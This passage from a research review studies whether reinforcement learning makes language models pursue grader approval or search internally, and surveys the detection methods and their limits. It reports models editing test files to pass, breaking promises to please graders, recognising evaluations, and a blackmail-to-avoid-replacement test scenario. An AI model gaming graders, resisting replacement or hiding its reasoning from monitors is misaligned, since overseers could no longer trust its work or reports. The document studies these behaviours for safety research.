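The researchers had no independent way to know what o3 was pursuing, so they also tested models whose aims they knew. They used supervised fine-tuning to train three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short Python problems, but on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two disagreed.

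The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader on all four sets, and the training moved it toward users on each. Changes in the gap therefore seem more reliable than its absolute size, which could also depend on how convincing the documents about each party are.

The second check used models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks. The reward depended only on whether a solution passed the tests, and the models learned to cheat by editing the test files.

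| Model | What the gap measures | Before the RL, or early in it | After the RL, or late in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | List comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | List comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |
| o3 checkpoints | Broken promises | 16 points | 78 points |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed much less than gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. This agreement mildly supports the method. However, the documents were about OpenAI, whose leadership may have little relevance to Kimi K2.5, so comparing each model with its own earlier version is safer than comparing the two models.

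These results also show that the rise was not unique to o3, although they involve RL that rewarded cheating. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so learning to exploit one kind of grader apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.

### Following a grader without searching

A model can have a large grader gap without searching. To choose quotation marks, for example, it only has to recall which kind the grader scores higher, without generating alternatives or working out what each would lead to. The Sokoban network does search for routes, but it has no concept of a grader.

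A predictor could also produce the gap. If RL had shifted a model's probabilities toward a character who writes to please graders, new information about the grader would change what that character writes. The gap is better evidence against the simplest form of the habits view, in which RL only reinforces particular actions that worked. A fixed habit of using single quotation marks would not reverse when the model's belief about the grader did, although a more general habit of doing whatever the grader prefers could explain the reversal.

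The promise test gives weak evidence of search in written reasoning, in which a model considers an option, predicts its result and rejects it. In one response, the last checkpoint wrote that it could admit it was unable to finish the task, predicted that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to break its promise. But Højmark and colleagues picked this response as an illustration, and written reasoning does not always determine what a model does. Researchers could test whether it did here by editing the reasoning to say that the grader would accept an honest failure, then checking whether the model keeps its promise.

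The gap also does not distinguish a final aim from a means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or want it in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Either kind of model would break the promise and write the code the grader prefers.

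A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining would have no reason to please a grader whose scores no longer affected anything. To test for this motive, researchers could fine-tune a model on documents describing such a grader and see whether it tries less to please the grader. If it didn't, the model might value approval itself, or might just have a habit of pleasing graders.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what it pursues. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, models sometimes reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers could not tell whether a model thought it was in training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post, expresses doubt that the model it discusses was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since the model could not yet manage long tasks. The model's limited abilities are a reason to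 expect its aim to be simple, but they do not measure its goals.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for representations of graders in the model's activations, using tens of thousands of training episodes from across RL. A second network translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader.

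In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not consider these figures precise, because the translating network can invent things and the method samples only a few tokens per episode.

Some early checkpoints also wrote about graders openly. One was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool when it began to list what "the grader probably checks", although nothing in the task mentioned grading. Anthropic did not see clear examples of this in the final model.

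Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, also tests whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model and grouped its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the AI grader. Grader awareness increased during training, mainly on the tasks that were easier to exploit.

They then steered the model away from thinking about graders. To find the steering directions, they recorded its activations on a short statement that the Assistant was writing code. They compared these with its activations on versions that also said a grader would judge the code or the Assistant was exploiting its judge. Steering made the model present minor decisions as judgement calls less often, and it also less often advertised its own good conduct or announced that it had followed the user's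 instructions. The steered model also received less reward.

This is causal evidence that a representation of the grader helped the model earn reward, mostly by affecting how it presented its work. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour under steering and does not consider the results a cause for concern. Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for their own work. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the same presentation habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other cues must also influence those habits.

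A model can also be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know that a teacher will mark an essay and still write what they believe. The o3 results give more direct evidence about whether a model would change its behaviour to suit the grader, while the Claude results show that a model can represent a grader without writing about it.

### Do instrumental goals become more common?

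Some goals, such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or escaping oversight, are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals. If RL turned a model into a capable optimizer, we might expect it to pursue them more often.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a test called InstrumentalEval to examine whether RL-trained models pursue instrumental goals. Comparing separately developed models cannot isolate the effect of RL, because they also differ in size, data and safety training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the test's 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of an instrumental goal, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

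| Checkpoint | Positive responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16 to 36% |
| After preference training, just before RL | 38.2% | 28 to 49% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34 to 58% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13 to 32% |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 5 to 20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rate that rose early in RL and then fell. The fall is much clearer than the rise. Positive responses dropped from 29 just before RL to 9 at the end, and the rate in a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of RL. There is little evidence that RL raised the rate at all. Most of the rise from 25.0% happened during preference training, before RL began, and the peak at step 200 is a single high point, with 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275.

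The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on which model judges the responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments matched GPT-4o's on 88% of responses from the final checkpoint but only 55% at step 200. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it answers. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, some of the fall could come from unfinished responses. Counting the unfinished responses at each checkpoint would show whether this matters.

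The prompts make it hard to tell whether a model is pursuing a goal or following instructions. In one, the model is told that it is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and is asked to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests such steps may only be doing what it was asked. The researchers tested whether harmful wording in the prompts could explain the trend by removing from the scores a pattern associated with that wording. Every checkpoint's average score stayed the same to three decimal places. If the procedure kept the averages fixed, this would happen whether or not the wording mattered, so the check does little to rule out an effect of wording.

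In RL on maths and programming, a model gains little by avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, which may explain why the rate did not rise. The result doesn't conflict with the findings on o3, because a model could pursue its grader's approval more strongly without also seeking power. It might even give harmless answers to win that approval. Since the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, researchers could measure the grader gap on the same models and check whether it rises while the signs of instrumental goals fall.

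## Could these measurements detect a shift toward optimization?

Current tests could probably detect a large change in what a language model pursues, because one of them detected such a change during OpenAI's o3 training. They could easily miss a new search inside the model. Researchers have traced an internal search in a network that plays Sokoban, but no study so far has confirmed one in a language model. Without a language model known to contain a search, researchers can't check how often their tests would miss one.

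### What a positive result would look like

Suppose a model working as a coding agent has to make a failing program pass its tests. It can repair the program or edit the tests. Researchers compare the model just before RL with the model after RL.

Behavioural evidence of a shift would be that the RL model uses more of its ability to make the tests pass than the earlier model does. For example, if researchers blocked the obvious repair, the earlier model might stop, even though it could carry out a second repair when told to. The RL model would find the second repair unprompted. A predictor imitating a persistent programmer would do the same, so this result would not show what happens inside the model.

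To show that a plan causes the model's actions, researchers would have to find a representation of the coming fix before the model has opened any file. Replacing "repair the program" with "edit the tests" in that representation should make the model open the test file first. If RL shifted the model toward optimization, this replacement should work better after RL than before.

Evidence of search requires the model to represent both fixes and estimate how well each would work. If researchers swapped only the two estimates, the RL model would switch to the other fix. The earlier model would not, either because it had no such estimates or because they did not control its choice.

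To show that the search serves a lasting objective, researchers would have to find out what the estimate measures. An estimate of whether the tests will pass is useful only for coding, but an estimate of whether a grader will approve could also guide how the model writes an essay or reports its own mistakes. The result would be positive if changing that one estimate redirected the RL model on all these tasks, even where the user had asked for something else, and the same change did not have such a broad effect on the model before RL.

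None of the studies so far ran either of the last two tests on a language model before and after RL.

| Method | What it measures | Training stages compared | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | How much better a goal predicts choices than uniform guessing does | None | Agents in a small grid world |
| Capability-adjusted score (Everitt and colleagues) | How fully a model uses its abilities for a stated goal | None | Commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sizes undisclosed |
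| Response probes (Dong and colleagues) | Whether activations predict properties of a coming response | Base and tuned | 8 billion parameters in that comparison |
| Feature injection in couplets (Lindsey and colleagues) | Whether a chosen ending shapes the line before it | None | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed |
| Rhyme steering (Maar and colleagues) | Whether changing a rhyme changes the ending and the line | Base and tuned | 32 billion parameters |
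| Rhyme patching (Ma and Rui) | Which token's activations control the rhyme | None | 70 billion parameters |
| Route tracing in Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Whether routes compete and the winner determines the move | Checkpoints during RL | A small game-playing network |
| Shared feature dictionaries (Du and colleagues, Shi and colleagues) | How much internal features change | Before and after RL | 7 billion parameters |
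| Written search trees (Shen and colleagues) | Which moves a model writes down and which it plays | Checkpoints during RL | 50 million parameters |
| Grader gap (Højmark and colleagues) | Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader | Four checkpoints of one RL run | o3, size undisclosed |
| Instrumental-goal test (Alparslan and colleagues) | Signs of goals such as avoiding shutdown | 16 checkpoints, from before RL to its end | 32 billion parameters |

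The two studies that followed the largest models through RL measured what the models pursue and did not test for internal search. If o3 had developed internal search during the RL run in which its grader gap grew, none of these tests would have shown it.

### False alarms

Greater ability can raise a score even if the mechanism behind it stays the same. Suppose steering redirects 90% of a model's rhymes both before and after RL, but the model rhymes in 50% of its couplets before RL and 80% after. The redirected rhyme would appear in 45% of couplets before RL and 72% after. Dividing by each checkpoint's usual rhyming rate gives 90% for both, which correctly shows no change in planning.

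Less varied output makes a model easier for a probe to predict, as the comparison of base and tuned models showed, but it also makes the model's answers harder to change in causal tests. Lowering an answer's probability from 60% to 50% takes a shift of only 0.4 in log odds, while lowering it from 99% to 50% takes 4.6. The same intervention might therefore change the answer before RL and not after, even if the representation had gained influence. Researchers should report both the shift in log odds and the share of outputs that changed, because a large shift in log odds can leave the output unchanged.

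A new answer format can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, as in the small Qwen model that Du and colleagues studied. A format change can also look like foresight. If the model opens every response with the same heading after training, it may choose the content of its answer several tokens later than before. A probe at the end of the prompt would then measure the two checkpoints at different stages of answering. Giving both checkpoints the same opening words would remove much of this difference.

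Probes can give false positives even when none of these things has changed. Ma and Rui compared how well a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break and at the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear advantage. From the probes alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three families plan at the line break, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. The other models may have copied the rhyme forward through attention without using the copy.

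Behaviour that earns reward by cheating is similarly ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It might have learned this as a fixed trick, without reasoning about what its grader rewards.

### Misses

A network can spread a mechanism over many components, so that changing any one of them has no effect. Ma and Rui found this in Gemma-3-27B, the one open model that clearly used the line break. Replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none, but replacing five redirected 46% of completions. If they had stopped at three, they would have concluded that these heads did not carry the rhyme.

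A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, as it apparently did in the grid study. A more flexible probe misses less but is more likely to compute the answer itself, so researchers cannot avoid both errors just by choosing the right probe.

If a model spreads a search over its written reasoning, tests of a single forward pass or of the text alone would not reliably detect the search.

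A feature dictionary trained on a base model has no entries for features that RL added, so it can't identify the changes a comparison is meant to find. Researchers can check for this problem by measuring how much of each checkpoint's activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the unexplained part grows during RL, the dictionary is missing something new, but even if it stays the same, it could still contain a small but important addition.

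Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment evaluations because it aims for the grader's approval, so a good score no longer distinguishes it from an aligned model. They add that training against bad behaviour might only teach such a model what graders reward. Comparing checkpoints doesn't solve this problem, because the ability to recognise tests may grow during RL. The later checkpoint would then look better behaved than the earlier one because it is better at recognising tests.

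### A proposed comparison

The following design is this reference's own proposal. Its parts address the errors above.

1. **Matched checkpoints.** Researchers test the base model, the supervised checkpoint from which RL starts, and several checkpoints during RL. They repeat the RL at least a few times from the same start, because one run cannot show how much results vary by chance.
2. **A supervised copy.** They take the checkpoint from just before RL and train it to predict the RL model's responses, including its written reasoning. They continue until the copy matches the RL model in accuracy, format and variety of answers.
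3. **Positive and negative controls.** They apply every test to networks that search in a way they understand, and to networks that give the same answers from memory. The people running the tests don't know which is which.
4. **Interventions fixed in advance.** They choose the layers, tokens, strengths and thresholds on one set of prompts, write them down, and then test on another set.

The most useful addition is a supervised copy, a model trained to imitate the RL model's own outputs. The supervised models in the study by Shi and colleagues learned from a different model's solutions, so they differed from the RL models in their outputs as well as their training method. A supervised copy would have much the same ability, uniformity and format as the RL model. If a test found search in the RL model but not in the copy, differences in those three properties would be unlikely to explain the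 result.

If the test found search in both, the result would be harder to interpret. Leela's network learned to look ahead when it was trained to predict the results of a search, so a copy trained to predict an optimizer's outputs might become an optimizer too. Or the test might respond to the outputs rather than the mechanism. The negative controls would help distinguish these cases because they produce the same outputs without searching.

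Positive controls for language models would take some work. The Sokoban network is available, but its recurrence and board-like layout make its search unusually easy to find. A small transformer would be closer to a language model, either one whose weights implement a search that researchers wrote by hand, or one that learned to find paths without writing out intermediate steps and whose mechanism researchers then traced.

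Fixing the interventions matters because there are so many possible ones. With 60 layers, 10 token positions and 5 strengths, researchers could run 3,000 tests. If each had a 1% chance of a false positive, we would expect 30 false positives in a model with no plan. Picking the best of many results also exaggerates the size of real effects. The 63% success rate that Ma and Rui report for Gemma-3-27B comes from the best layer they tried, so new prompts might well give a lower rate. That effect is large enough to remain after such a drop, but a difference between two checkpoints could be much smaller.

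Researchers should still fit probes and steering directions again for each checkpoint, using the same method each time.

### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a given RL run produced an optimizer. A test detects 80% of optimizers and raises a false alarm for 10% of other models. These figures are only for illustration. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would produce optimizers, and the test would detect 80 of them. It would also raise 90 false alarms among the other 900. The chance that an alarm is correct is

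80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%.

Making the test perfectly sensitive would raise the share of correct alarms only to 53%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 82%. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, an alarm from both would be correct 88% of the time. But two probes that both respond to uniform output would tend to be wrong together.

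Researchers can estimate a test's miss rate only by trying it on positive controls. If the miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all ten out of ten controls is (1 − m)¹⁰. This is 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A test that detects all ten positive controls could therefore still miss up to about a quarter of optimizers, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 detections out of 59. Likewise, ten negative controls without an alarm still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. At that rate, only about a quarter of alarms in the example above would be correct.

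These limits also assume that the controls resemble the systems researchers care about, but a search that somebody designed may be much easier to find than one that RL produced.

### How well current audits perform

A newer tool translates activations into English, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so it learns to describe what the activation contains. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

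The researchers applied this to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description. The second copy converted both versions back into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is evidence that a plan causally influences the output in a much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

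Another experiment came closer to measuring the evaluation that search requires. As in the earlier example with o3, the prompt called for an odd number but showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions indicated that it was representing the reward and comparing odd and even answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edited versions to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often than with random steering.

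The edit therefore changed the criterion and, with it, the choice. But the prompt had supplied the criterion, so the experiment provides little evidence about a lasting objective. The descriptions also don't establish that the model weighed its options. The network that writes them is a language model that first learned to imitate summaries written by Claude, and it may describe a choice as deliberation because people usually do. A better test would edit the description of only one option's value.

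The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, descriptions of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as the system trained. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what a model is thinking that way.

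Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could at least check that their readings of test recognition moved in the right direction. The descriptions referred to a test more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. That is a low rate of false alarms, although with so few sessions the true rate could be as high as 14%.

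In one test on a model with planted misalignment, AI agents that could use the readouts were also better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. This is useful because auditors of a real model won't know which data to suspect. But the test covered one model with one planted problem, and by the calculation above, a single detected control rules out only miss rates above 95%. The planted problem also concerned what the model does and why, so finding it doesn't show that the readouts would reveal a search.

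Reviews of developers' own audits raise the same concern about missed problems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all contexts, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment assessment. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

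That is a judgment about sensitivity rather than a measured miss rate. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's earlier review (2026) of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might recognise tests.

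### Optimism and doubt

The tools are improving quickly. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved method for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original version averaged over many tokens, some of which contributed mostly noise. The new one sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning. An estimate of how good an option is would be one such value, so such a method might help researchers find the evaluation step that the couplet studies could not show.

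Researchers can also compare two checkpoints of a model, such as Olmo 3, on the same prompts to detect a change without understanding the whole model. The grader gap shows that a well-designed contrast can work even on a large reasoning model whose internals nobody has examined.

Recent models give one reason to doubt that these measurements would detect a shift toward optimization. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their search in their layers and less in text, the tests that are easiest to run will miss more of it.

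Lindsey also explains that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, toward research that could help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The new priorities include detecting misalignment that models do not put into words, which could reveal what a model pursues. But the best evidence of internal search came from tracing a small network's weights in detail, and nobody has shown that a partial analysis of a large model can replace that.

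Lindsey observes that alignment training often generalises poorly, changing Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts, which complicates the search for a lasting objective. If RL on coding has similarly narrow effects, a model might search for ways to satisfy a grader when it writes programs but not on other tasks. Researchers would miss this objective if they tested only essays, and would think it more general than it is if they tested only programs. They would have to run the same intervention across many kinds of task to tell which ones the model pursues the objective in.
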